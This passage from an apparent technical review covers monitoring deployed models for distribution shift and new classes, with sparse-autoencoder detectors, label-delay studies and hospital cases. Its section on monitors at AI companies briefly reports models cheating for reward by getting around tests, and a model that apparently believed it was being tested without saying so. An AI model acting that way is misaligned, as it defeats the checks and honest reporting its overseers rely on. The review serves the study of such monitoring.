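WATCH doesn't distinguish new classes from other changes. If frogs appear in a stream of vehicle photographs, they look too different from the earlier images for reweighting to account for them, so both martingales would probably rise, as they might after a lens cracks. If a website adds a new option for the same users, only the main martingale would rise, as it would after a change in a labelling rule. The main martingale also can't be updated until labels arrive, and by then the person who labelled a photograph "frog" has already discovered the new class.

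### Limits of the guarantee

The 5% limit applies only to false alarms. Whether the monitor detects a change depends on the score. If the score is the network's confidence, and the network is as confident about frogs as about cars, the frogs don't change the distribution of scores, so the monitor can't detect them.

The bets must also suit the type of change. Kuang and Xia kept the mean of the scores the same but increased their standard deviation from 1 to 1.5, so that more scores were unusually high or low. After 1,000 inputs, tests that bet on the average rank had detected almost none of these changes, while a test that bet on the distance from the middle rank had detected almost all of them. A new class could have a similar effect if the network is very confident about some items in the class and very unsure about others.

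An operator can combine several kinds of bet by averaging the gamblers' wealth. An average of fair games is also fair, so an alarm when the average reaches 20 keeps the 5% limit. The operator could also average over separate gamblers for each of a network's ten labels. If frogs affect only the images labelled "automobile", the gambler for that label has to reach almost 200 on its own. If its wealth grows by a factor of 1.2 per image, this takes about 30 of those images. A separate alarm for each label, set at 20, would need only about 17, but the chance of at least one false alarm could be about 40%.

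These guarantees also assume that the inputs before the change are independent draws from one distribution. Video breaks this assumption. If a camera records the same car for 100 frames, all 100 scores will have similar ranks, so a gambler who bets that the next rank will be close to the last can become rich even though nothing has changed. Nightfall causes a similar problem if all the reference data were recorded during the day.

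Finally, Ville's inequality limits alarms only while the distribution of scores stays the same. If airplanes become more common and this shifts the scores, an alarm counts as correct even if the network still labels every image correctly. Some tests try to react only to harmful changes, but the input-only monitors described here can also react to harmless ones. An alarm also doesn't show whether the cause is a new class.

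## Internal features as the concepts to watch

An alarm based on distances or ranks shows that something has changed, but the operator still has to find out what. A detector that monitored internal features with recognizable meanings could make this easier. For example, it might show that a feature for reptiles is now active on 4% of images, up from 1%.

Much of the research on such features concerns language models. These models pose a new problem because they generate text and have no fixed list of classes to compare with the stream.

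### What is new to a language model?

The class-based definition of concept evolution doesn't directly apply to language models. A language model has a fixed set of outputs, one for each token (a word or part of a word) it can write next, but a new subject rarely needs a new token. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot starts to receive questions about a drug approved after the chatbot was trained. It can spell the drug's name with existing tokens, so it can give a fluent but wrong answer.

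The questions could be new relative to the network's internal features in several ways. The network may have no feature for the drug, so its existing features describe the questions poorly. It may represent the drug by an unusual combination of features, such as those for diabetes, injections and weight loss. Or it may use an existing feature for weight-loss drugs, so each question looks ordinary and only the number of such questions changes.

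Whether something counts as a new concept also depends on how finely the features divide up a subject. A new drug is a new concept if the network has a separate feature for each drug, but only another example of an old concept if it has a single feature for all medicines. The same problem arose with dog breeds, where the classifier's labels determined how finely to divide them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

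Single units are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that networks represent more features than they have units, by using overlapping directions in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network meant to recover these directions. Its hidden layer is wider than its input, unlike an ordinary autoencoder's, but most of its hidden units are zero for any given input.

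Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, use the standard form:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz

Here x is the vector of activations for one token at one layer, z gives the strength of each internal feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Each column of D is the direction that belongs to one feature. Training chooses W, b and D to minimize

‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes feature activity. The constant λ sets the balance between them.

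Suppose a layer has two units and the SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can reconstruct the activations (3, 4) perfectly from the first two features, with strengths 3 and 4, or from the third feature alone, with strength 5. The penalty is 7λ in the first case and 5λ in the second, so training favours the single feature.

SAEs used in practice are much larger. For Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with downloadable weights, Suresh and colleagues used an SAE that converts 4,096 activations into 65,536 features. Instead of using the penalty, a top-k SAE keeps only the k strongest features for each input.

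The equations don't specify what any feature means. To name a feature, researchers usually collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what those inputs have in common.

### The energy score

Suresh and colleagues expected unfamiliar inputs to have a high reconstruction error, to activate many features, or both. They combine the two signs in an energy score:

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖²/s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

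Here s is the median reconstruction error on the training data, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which feature i is active. Suppose an input has 1.5 times the median error, which contributes 1.5, and activates two features, each with a strength of 2. The feature active on 1% of training examples adds 2 × log 99, or 9.2, and the one active on 90% subtracts 4.4. The total is 6.3, mostly from the rare feature.

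Almost any text might resemble something in the training data of a large language model, so Suresh and colleagues first trained a small model on simple stories with essentially no typos. It was a version of GPT-2 with 25 million parameters that read one character at a time. They then added typos to new stories. When every word had a typo, the network's sixth layer activated nearly 30% more features than on clean text.

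The table shows how well three scores separated clean stories from stories with typos. Entropy measures the uncertainty in the network's prediction of the next character.

| Score | AUROC, typos in 20% of words | AUROC, typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The energy score was the best of the three, but the Mahalanobis distance came close without an SAE.

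A suitable threshold also depends on how rare the unfamiliar texts are. With the threshold two standard deviations above the mean for clean text, the energy score flagged 99.8% of the stories with typos in 80% of their words, and 2.3% of the clean ones. If 1% of a stream had that many typos, about 30% of the flags would be correct. Raising the threshold to three standard deviations would increase that share to about 82%, and the detector would still find 89% of the stories with typos.

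Suresh and colleagues also added typos to MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. With typos in 5% of the words, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, and that of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, fell from 91.3% to 86.5%. The number of active features in Llama rose as its accuracy fell, but the typos caused both changes, so this doesn't show that the additional features caused the errors.

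Some of Llama's drop in accuracy may come from questions it had memorized. On a version of MMLU designed to exclude questions from training data, its accuracy fell by only 7.4 percentage points, from 53.7% to 46.3%, even with typos in 75% of the words. The number of active features rose by about 10%.

Like reconstruction error, the energy score is a single number, so it can't show what is unfamiliar about an input. For the small network, the average score was 528 on clean stories, 569 on stories with typos in half the words, 558 on modern poems and 600 on Shakespeare. An operator who saw only these scores couldn't tell typos from a shift to poetry.

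The score could also miss a concept for which the SAE has no feature. If s uses the same units as the error it divides, the first term is about 1 for a typical input, so almost all of the average score of 528 comes from the second term. A concept that raised the reconstruction error without activating rare features would then barely change the score.

Individual features might explain a high score, but they are less stable than the total. SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn different features. Suresh and colleagues repeated their experiments with three new starting points and still got nearly identical energy results. They therefore treat the SAE as a description of the whole activation space and don't rely on any single feature having a clear meaning.

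### Named features in image classifiers

Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, do try to name the features. Their method, SAID, trains a top-k SAE on each of several layers of an image classifier. For every known class, it stores the mean feature vector μ at each layer. When a new image arrives, SAID compares the image's features z with the mean for the predicted class, using the cosine similarity

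s = (z · μ)/(‖z‖ ‖μ‖)

Feature strengths are never negative, so the result lies between 0 (no active features in common) and 1 (the same features in the same proportions). SAID averages the result over the layers and flags the image if the average is below a threshold. If the network labels a frog "automobile", the frog may activate few of the features that automobiles usually activate, which would make its similarity low.

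Karmacharya and colleagues tested SAID on two networks trained on ImageNet, a vision transformer (ViT) and the older ResNet-50. They compared it with seven other methods on eight collections of unfamiliar images. The table shows AUROCs in percent. In each collection's row, "best other" is the highest score among those seven methods. In the last row, it is the highest average achieved by any one of them.

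| Unfamiliar images | SAID, ViT | Best other, ViT | SAID, ResNet-50 | Best other, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard (categories similar to ImageNet's) | 72.6 | 72.6 | 64.3 | 72.5 |
| NINCO (objects outside ImageNet's classes) | 87.3 | 87.2 | 78.4 | 81.9 |
| iNaturalist (nature photographs) | 96.4 | 97.2 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | 92.9 | 92.4 | 87.5 | 89.7 |
| Textures | 95.3 | 92.5 | 97.6 | 97.6 |
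| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.6 | 94.7 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes) | 98.2 | 95.0 | 99.6 | 97.9 |
| COVID (medical scans) | 98.1 | 96.1 | 97.6 | 98.5 |
| Average | 92.4 | 89.4 | 89.6 | 89.3 |

SAID had the best average on both networks, but only narrowly on ResNet-50. With the ViT, it led clearly only on textures, digits, clothes and medical scans, which look very different from most ImageNet photographs. On the first four collections, which are more like the new classes that might appear in a stream of photographs, SAID was never more than half a point ahead. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the known images, it also accepted 84% of the unfamiliar images in SSB-Hard.

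Some of SAID's success comes from using several layers. Adding intermediate layers to the last one improved SAID's AUROC on every collection, but also improved a nearest-neighbour method that used the raw activations. The best layer varied, with NINCO images easiest to detect at the last layer and textures easier at an earlier one.

To name a feature, Karmacharya and colleagues showed GPT-5.5 the 25 training images that activated it most strongly and asked it to describe briefly what they had in common. These names fitted familiar images better than unfamiliar ones. A poor fit is therefore some evidence that an image is new, but the names are also least reliable on the images an operator most needs to understand. For example, a frog might activate a feature named "green fruit", which would mislead the operator about the new class.

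### Evidence against relying on features

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAE features help to recognize known properties of a text. The study trained probes, which are simple classifiers that use a network's activations, on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". Some probes used SAE features, and others used the activations directly.

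In eight of the tasks, the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language or by having cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Probes on SAE features often did worse on these texts than plain logistic regression on the activations. Under ordinary conditions, adding SAE probes to the methods a researcher could choose from slightly lowered the average result.

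Part of the problem was that the probes used irrelevant features. The eight features most useful for the living-room task in training included one for "objects and materials related to scientific experiments". A probe that used only the most relevant of the eight had an AUROC 0.024 higher on the changed texts.

These results don't directly show that SAEs are bad at detecting change. A feature that stops responding when the language changes is bad for a probe but might be useful for a change detector. But the operator could misinterpret the change. If users switched from English to French, a feature for living rooms might become less active even though they mentioned living rooms as often as before.

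Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied how features respond when a prompt changes but the request stays the same. They altered 1,000 English prompts in six ways, including adding an irrelevant sentence, wrapping the request in a different format, and making small edits to words or punctuation. In all 27 SAEs they tested, from eight language models, changes of context or format had a stronger recurring effect on the features than small edits did.

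Mei and Ma selected features that changed strongly and usually in the same direction across several versions of a prompt. On new versions, these features moved in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for randomly selected features. The changes also affected classifiers' decisions. Mei and Ma trained linear classifiers on SAE features to recognize unsafe prompts, then tried to predict which prompts the classifiers would repeatedly misjudge after rewording. For the classifier that used features from Gemma 3 4B, adding the recurring changes to the original classification margin raised the AUROC of this prediction from 0.863 to 0.935.

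These changes are regular, which is a problem for a monitor. If the pharmacy adds a standard greeting to every prompt, many features may shift together even though customers are asking the same questions. A larger window would average out random variation but make this false alarm more certain.

### From unusual prompts to trends

The energy score and SAID both judge one input at a time. To detect a trend, a monitor has to compare how often something happens in different windows. It may find a change even if no single input is unusual.

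The shares pᵢ in the energy score suggest a way to do this. The operator first measures how often each feature is active on ordinary prompts. For each new window, the monitor counts the prompts that activate each feature and tests whether its count is higher or lower than chance would explain.

Suppose a feature for weight-loss drugs is active on 0.1% of the pharmacy's prompts. In a window of 10,000 prompts, it should be active on about 10, give or take 3. If a new drug prompts 30 more questions that activate the feature, the count rises to about 40. A detector that checks prompts one at a time, with a threshold that lets the 10 ordinary questions pass, would probably let the other 30 pass too.

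Testing each of the 65,536 features at the 5% level would raise about 3,300 false alarms in every unchanged window. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a window below 5%, the monitor could flag a feature only when its count is so high that it would occur by chance less than once in a million windows. In this example, a count of 30 would be high enough, so a count of 40 would raise an alarm.

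Rare features make this possible. The 30 extra questions make up only 0.3% of the window and would hardly affect the distances between embedding distributions described earlier. They would also be undetectable in the count of a common feature, because a feature active on 10% of prompts has an expected count of 1,000, which typically varies by about 30 by chance.

The monitor has to repeat the test for every window, so the operator could assign one gambler to each feature and average their wealth, as described earlier. But if only one gambler succeeds, that gambler's wealth has to reach about 1.3 million instead of 20.

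Longer prompts have more chances to activate any given feature, so the monitor should compare prompts of similar length or count tokens instead of prompts. The baseline should come from the pharmacy's own prompts, because general conversations contain a different mix of subjects. If the prompt format changes, the operator can put the old reference prompts into the new format and measure the baseline again.

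Even then, the monitor can count only the features that the SAE has. If the SAE has no suitable feature for the new drug, the operator could count prompts with high energy scores, but that count wouldn't show what those prompts are about.

These four studies all used fixed collections of texts or images. None tested feature frequencies on a real stream, so their results don't show how long an alarm would take or how many false alarms an operator would get over months of use.

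### When the network itself changes

If a network stays fixed, any change in its activations must come from its inputs. After an update, the same input can produce different activations, so a monitor fitted to the old network may raise an alarm even when the stream has not changed.

The monitor can also stop detecting a concept it used to detect. An SAE feature is active only if wᵢ·x + bᵢ is positive. Suppose wᵢ has length 1, bᵢ is −4, and the network represents insulin by a vector of length 5 in the direction of wᵢ. The feature then has a strength of 1. If fine-tuning turns that vector 40 degrees away from wᵢ, wᵢ·x falls from 5 to about 3.8, and the feature's strength drops to zero. The network may still represent insulin as well as before, but the monitor no longer detects questions about it.

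#### Aligning neurons with ConceptEvo

Comparing two versions of a network requires a way to match their parts. *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022) introduces ConceptEvo for this purpose. The paper uses "concept evolution" to mean changes in what individual neurons respond to during training, not the appearance of new classes in a stream.

ConceptEvo places neurons from different networks, or from different stages of training, on one map:

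1. It takes a fully trained base network and finds the images that activate each neuron most strongly.
2. It gives each neuron a position. Neurons that share many of these images move close together, and random pairs move apart.
3. It gives each image a position, chosen so that the average position of a neuron's top images is close to the neuron's own.
4. It places each neuron n of any other network at the average position of that neuron's top images Xₙ:

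vₙ = (1/|Xₙ|) Σ vₓ, summed over the images x in Xₙ

The method works because both networks process the same images. If a neuron in each responds most strongly to car wheels, the two neurons end up in the same part of the map, even if they belong to different layers.

Park and colleagues also measure whether a neuron's change matters for a class by calculating the share of the class's images for which the change would raise the class's logit. For "bow tie", important changes included neurons that had come to respond to hands, necks and faces. More than 70% of the bow-tie images showed a person wearing a bow tie.

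The map also revealed training problems. When Park and colleagues trained VGG16 with too high a learning rate, its neurons quickly lost the ability to detect most concepts. Another VGG16, trained without a standard protection against overfitting, improved rapidly on its training images while its neurons changed slowly.

After an update, an operator could use such a map to check whether the neurons a monitor relies on still respond to the same things. But the map comes from the base network's concepts, so if a neuron learns to detect something the base network never represented, ConceptEvo places it at an average of existing positions, where it may look like a mixture of old concepts.

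#### Measuring feature drift

Another approach is to keep the SAE fixed and measure how each feature changes. Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, do this while fine-tuning language models on a series of tasks. They define the drift of feature i on a set of texts as

dᵢ = average of |fᵢ(new network) − fᵢ(reference)|

where fᵢ is the feature's strength and the average covers every token in the texts. The reference is usually the feature's strength in the original network. The texts are the same for both networks, so any drift must come from the update and not from the stream.

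Ning and colleagues use the measure to prevent forgetting. Their training method penalizes drift in features it should preserve and too little change in features the new task needs. They found this more selective than protecting individual weights. Protecting weights restricted the features of other tasks 91% to 96% as much as those of the protected task, compared with 43% to 61% for protecting features.

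They didn't use the measure to test monitors, but it would suit that purpose. Before installing an update, an operator could run stored reference prompts through the old and updated networks and measure the drift of each feature the monitor uses. The operator should compare this average change with the feature's usual activity. If a feature has a strength of 2 on 1% of tokens and the update stops it from activating, its drift is only 0.02, even though the monitor has lost the feature.

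If the drift is large, the operator can measure new baselines with the old SAE or train a new SAE. New baselines correct the expected frequencies but can't restore a feature that no longer responds. A new SAE may recover that feature, but its features will be in a different order and may divide up subjects differently, so the operator has to match them to the old ones or name them again.

### Monitors at AI companies

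Some AI companies now examine internal activity to look for unwanted behaviour in their models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes a change of direction at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its interpretability team had mainly tried to explain networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts, but it now prioritises research that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people can learn less from the text alone.

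According to Lindsey, this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect internal activations directly. The team also helps investigate past misbehaviour, because the explanation often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool for inspecting activations, an autoencoder that uses a written description in place of a list of features. One language model turns an activation vector into text, and another tries to reconstruct the vector from that text. Both start as copies of the model under study and are trained together to reduce the reconstruction error.

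Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that people can read these descriptions directly, whereas they have to interpret the complicated output of tools such as SAEs. Text also isn't limited to a fixed list of features, so it could in principle describe the pharmacy's new drug even if no single feature represents it. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't explicitly reward truthful descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods. In one study, the descriptions indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested, though it hadn't said so in its answers.

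Other groups have also turned to practical uses. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, presents probes that detect when a model is cheating to earn a reward, such as by looking for a way around a test. Goodfire describes the probes as efficient enough to use in real time at large scale.

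Such a probe is built to detect a kind of behaviour that its designers have already identified, much as a classifier is built to detect a known class. A probe for cheating could therefore miss an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour, and its alarm rate might stay the same while that misbehaviour spread. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers have a poor understanding of how well they work and where they fail.

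## Why detection matters once a model is in use

The argument for running a monitor despite these uncertainties depends on five claims:

1. Deployed models meet inputs that differ from their training data.
2. These changes make the models less accurate.
3. Correct labels arrive too late to reveal the loss.
4. A signal that needs no labels rises when accuracy falls.
5. Someone can respond usefully to an alarm.

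A monitor adds work without making the model safer if inputs don't change or if label-free signals don't track harm. There is good evidence that inputs change, but much less that these signals track harm. Much of the evidence comes from hospitals, which keep detailed records of both inputs and outcomes.

### Do deployed models get worse?

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) simulated the deployment of a network that predicts whether a hospital patient will die within two weeks. They used the records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals, training on data from 2010 to 2018 and testing on 2019 and 2020. Their detector applies maximum mean discrepancy to the network's output probabilities, so it needs no labels.

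In further experiments on the same records, the detector found differences between age groups and between academic and community hospitals. It also found changes after one hospital altered how many BNP and D-dimer tests it ran (blood tests for heart failure and blood clots, respectively). But it found no change when two hospitals adopted a more sensitive test for heart damage. For COVID-19, it found no change when the whole pandemic period was compared with earlier data, but 14-day windows revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave.

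This network's two labels, death and survival, still covered every patient after COVID-19 appeared, so the new disease wasn't concept evolution for it. But COVID-19 was a new class for a network that identifies the cause of pneumonia. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* uses COVID-19 and bacterial pneumonia to illustrate how a new class can reach a model in clinical use.

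The table shows how some of the changes affected the Toronto network's AUROC.

| Change | Patients | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Move from community to academic hospitals | Aged 65 or older | −0.05 |
| Move from community to academic hospitals | Younger than 65 | +0.07 |
| Number of BNP tests | Nervous system diseases | −0.26 |
| Number of BNP tests | Mental and neurodevelopmental disorders | −0.23 |
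| Number of D-dimer tests | Digestive diseases | −0.16 |
| Number of D-dimer tests | Cancers and other tumours | −0.11 |

These losses are large, but they come from selected groups of patients, some of which may be small. Subasri and colleagues calculated the published error margins by retraining the network five times from different random starting weights, so the margins measure variation between networks, not the chance variation that comes from having few patients.

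A model's score can fall in use for reasons other than change over time. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports a modest but statistically significant fall in AUROC when a model that predicts death after surgery moved into live use. The original data covered inpatients and outpatients, but the new data covered only inpatients. Inpatients are probably harder to rank by risk because they include fewer obviously low-risk cases, so the score might have fallen even if nothing had changed over time.

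*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) avoids this problem in its study of models that predict suicide attempts. It tests an old model and a newly trained one on patients from the same year, so a harder group of patients would lower both models' scores. It defines the "aging effect" as the relative difference between the two scores. For example, if the new model scores 0.80 and a three-year-old model scores 0.76, the aging effect is 5%.

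Degradation is common but not inevitable. *High Time for Pathology AI* describes a study by Vela and colleagues that found it in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset from several fields. The paper cautions that this figure isn't an estimate for pathology tools. In one case, according to *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*, hospitals had to switch off a widely used sepsis alert during the pandemic because it couldn't adapt to the changing mix of patients.

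These cases show that models can get worse after deployment, but they mostly involve changes in patients, tests and hospitals. They provide little evidence of how often new classes cause the decline.

### How late do labels arrive?

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time between a decision and its label the "blind period". It varies by task and can last months or years for medical outcomes, much longer than for card fraud. Confirming a suspected problem can take a bank six months or more, and the bank also needs time to test and approve any repair.

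Solozobov tested what a monitor can reveal during this period, using 590,540 online transactions from 182 days, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Solozobov trained a simple classifier on the first 30 days. Over five later windows, the monitor tracked the classifier's scores, its uncertainty and the distribution of 52 input features. Solozobov altered the later data in three ways.

| Alteration | Inputs | Labels | Windows in which the monitor detected it |
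|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in three features | Change | Same | 5 of 5 |
| Noise in features and flipped labels | Change | Change | 5 of 5 |
| Some fraud relabelled as legitimate | Same | Change | 0 of 5 |

In the last case, the classifier's F1 fell to 0.008 in the final window, compared with 0.142 on unaltered data. Every label-free signal stayed exactly the same because the inputs hadn't changed. Solozobov concludes that operators need periodic checks with true labels.

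The perfect detection rates in the first two cases relied on a comparison that a real operator could not make. Solozobov combined the signals with the age and availability of labels into one score, and counted a change as detected if this score was more than 0.05 below its value on an unaltered copy of the same window. Even on unaltered data, the score fell from 0.75 to 0.29 over the five windows, largely because labels became older and scarcer. An operator would have done better to watch the feature signal alone, which dropped from 0.95 to zero in the first window with added noise.

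Other tasks have much shorter delays. In the Toronto study, the label arrives two weeks after each prediction, so an alarm that doesn't need labels can warn only about two weeks earlier than counting errors would. The delay can be even shorter if people check the model's work. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 imaging algorithms in use at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. For four of them, radiologists can accept an output, reject it or send it for correction, so feedback arrives almost at once.

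Automation can remove this feedback. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers systems that report normal X-rays without a radiologist. Hospitals usually find errors by comparing different readings of the same scan, which they can't do if no person reads it. The paper suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the system reports as normal. A label-free monitor is therefore most useful when people no longer check the model's work.

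### Separating harmful changes from harmless ones

One objection to monitoring a model's inputs is that many changes in them do no harm. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) trained a network on clean handwritten digits and tested it on altered ones. Some alterations barely affected its accuracy. Only moving the digit within the image, which people would probably find the least confusing change, consistently raised the error rate by more than 10 percentage points. In another test, they added three levels of fog to CIFAR-10 photographs, and only the thickest consistently did significant harm. A monitor that compared input distributions could raise an alarm in all these cases, and its operator might learn to ignore it.

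#### Measuring harm with labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas propose monitoring the model's risk instead, which is its average loss. The loss could be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, in which case the risk is the error rate. The operator chooses a tolerance ε, and the test looks for evidence that

risk in use > risk before deployment + ε

Since neither risk is known exactly, the test works with bounds:

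1. It uses a labelled sample from before deployment to calculate an upper bound U on the original risk.
2. After each new label, it calculates a lower bound Lₜ on the risk in use. These bounds form a confidence sequence, which means that they are all correct at once with a chosen probability.
3. It raises an alarm when Lₜ > U + ε.

If U and the sequence of lower bounds each have a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The operator can check the result after every label, as with the betting-based alarms described earlier.

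Suppose a model mislabels 10% of a sample of 1,000 items. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulation, U was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured risk for a sample of this size, so here U would be about 12.5%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm would sound when the lower bound on the error rate in use passes about 17.5%.

If the stream keeps changing, the test monitors the average risk since deployment, so a long good period can hide a later decline, as with DDM. For example, if the error rate is 10% for 10,000 items and then rises to 30%, the average takes 6,000 more items to reach 17.5%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also defines harm by this average. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every item and raising an alarm when any test does. But this guarantees only an average run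 length of at least 1/δ, where δ is each test's false alarm limit. With δ at 5%, that is 20 items, so the operator would need a much stricter limit.

The labels can arrive late, and not every item needs one. But the test can't detect harm until enough labels have arrived.

#### Predicting errors without labels

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the missing labels with a second model, the error estimator, which predicts how wrong the first model is likely to be on each input. The estimator only needs to give higher values to inputs with larger errors, even if it doesn't predict the size of those errors accurately.

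Amoukou and colleagues train the estimator on labelled data, then use more labelled data to set thresholds for a "high" true error and a "high" estimated error. They search for the pair of thresholds that catches the most high errors while keeping false flags below 20% of all flags.

Suppose 10% of inputs have high errors before deployment, and the estimator flags 10% of inputs, 8% correctly and 2% wrongly. Later it flags 18%. If wrong flags still make up at most 2% of inputs, at least 16% have high errors, which is more than the original 10%, so the model has got worse. The actual test also subtracts margins for chance variation.

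Amoukou and colleagues prefer a more sensitive version, which compares the 16% with the 8% that the estimator flagged correctly before deployment. Both figures subtract the same 2% for wrong flags, so the test effectively compares 18% with 10% to check whether the estimator flags more inputs than it used to. It still tests for a change in the inputs, but it focuses on changes related to errors.

The limit on false alarms therefore depends on the assumption that wrong flags don't become more common. A new camera could break this assumption if the estimator rated its photographs as difficult but the model still labelled them correctly. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations in realistic tests, though they don't claim the assumption always holds exactly.

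A new class can also go undetected. The estimator has learned from mistakes on known classes, so it may treat a frog as an automobile that is easy to classify. The share of flagged inputs then stays the same even though the model mislabels every frog. The assumption doesn't prevent this, because it only limits false alarms.

Amoukou and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one that monitors the average estimated error. Over thousands of artificial changes to four tables of data, their method detected 83% of the harmful changes and 11% of its alarms were false, versus 67% and 41% for the simpler method. The comparison isn't quite even, because each method had its own definition of harm. 41% of the changes counted as harmful under the new method's definition but only 17% under the simpler one's, which makes a false alarm less likely for the new method.

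They also trained a model for each US state on census data from 2014 and tested it on other states and later years. Only 2% of the new method's alarms were false, but it detected 48% of the harmful changes, compared with 1% for the simpler method. Alarms based on predicted errors can therefore be much more trustworthy, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that a model still works.

#### How much harm does a new class do?

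A new class differs from fog or blur because a classifier without an output for it gets every one of its items wrong. If the known classes keep their error rate e, and the new class makes up a share α of the stream, the overall error rate rises by

α(1 − e)

If a model has an error rate of 5% on the classes it knows, a new class that makes up 10% of the stream raises the overall error rate by 9.5 percentage points, because the model misclassifies every example of that class. This partly answers the objection that detectors raise alarms over harmless changes, since an alarm caused by a new class does reflect a loss of accuracy.

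A tolerance can also let a new class go undetected. With a tolerance of 5 points and the same error rate, a class that makes up less than about 5.3% of the stream counts as harmless. This may be reasonable for a rare kind of bird but not for a rare, dangerous infection. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test allows any loss with a fixed maximum, so the operator could give dangerous mistakes more weight, but someone has to anticipate those mistakes before anyone has seen the new class.

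### What to do after an alarm

*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that laboratories decide in advance which signal levels should trigger a warning and which should stop the system. It lists investigation, temporary suspension and a supervised update among the possible responses, and treats retraining as an option only after someone has found the cause. The table compares the main choices when the cause may be a new class.

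| Response | Main cost | Effect if there is a new class |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold labels for flagged items | The model does less work | Prevents mistakes only on the items flagged |
| Send flagged items to a person | Staff time | The person can recognize the class |
| Label a sample | Expert time and some delay | Shows whether there is a new class |
| Retrain | Labels, testing and approval | Works if the model gains a new output |
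| Roll back to an older version | Loss of later improvements | Usually none, since the older version lacks the class too |

When a model's output is withheld, people have to do the work instead. The Mayo Clinic uses an algorithm to outline arteries in the head and neck. When it failed to produce a result, specialists had to start from scratch, and the median turnaround rose from 19 to 44 minutes. Sending every flagged item to a person can also overwhelm the staff, as would often have happened with the deepfake-speech monitor.

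Labelling a sample is usually a better first step, and even a weak detector can reduce the number of images to label. If frogs make up 1% of a stream, an operator has to label about 300 random images for a 95% chance of finding at least one frog. At the precision calculated earlier for DeepStreamCE, just under 4%, the operator would need to label only about 80 flagged images for the same chance. A random sample is still useful alongside the flagged one because it can reveal classes that the detector never flags.

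Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Retrain?*, build regular labelling into the detector. Their method, CDSeer, groups recent items into clusters and asks experts to label a few from each, at most about 1% of the data. It uses these labels to train a second model and raises an alarm when this model starts to disagree more often with the deployed one. Because the second model keeps learning from new labels, CDSeer can detect a change in the labelling rule even if the inputs stay the same. On data from the telecoms company Ericsson, CDSeer had 57.1% higher precision than an earlier method that used 100 times as many labels.

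Retraining can work well when the known labels still apply. Subasri and colleagues updated their network whenever the detector found a change, which significantly improved its predictions during the pandemic. Retraining on poorly chosen data can also make a model worse, as earlier examples showed. When a new class appears, retraining with the old list of labels would only make the network misclassify it more consistently.

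An alarm is most useful if it points to a cause that someone can fix. At the Mayo Clinic, weekly counts showed that one algorithm had stopped receiving scans. The staff discovered that the description attached to the scans had changed, so the routing software no longer recognized them. They ran the algorithm by hand until they corrected the routing rules. The clinic also gets an alert when a scanner model appears for the first time, and this alert is easy to interpret because the record includes the scanner's name.

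Someone also has to be responsible for acting on an alarm. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* draws on interviews to describe a lack of clear responsibility for this work in hospitals.

### What official bodies ask for

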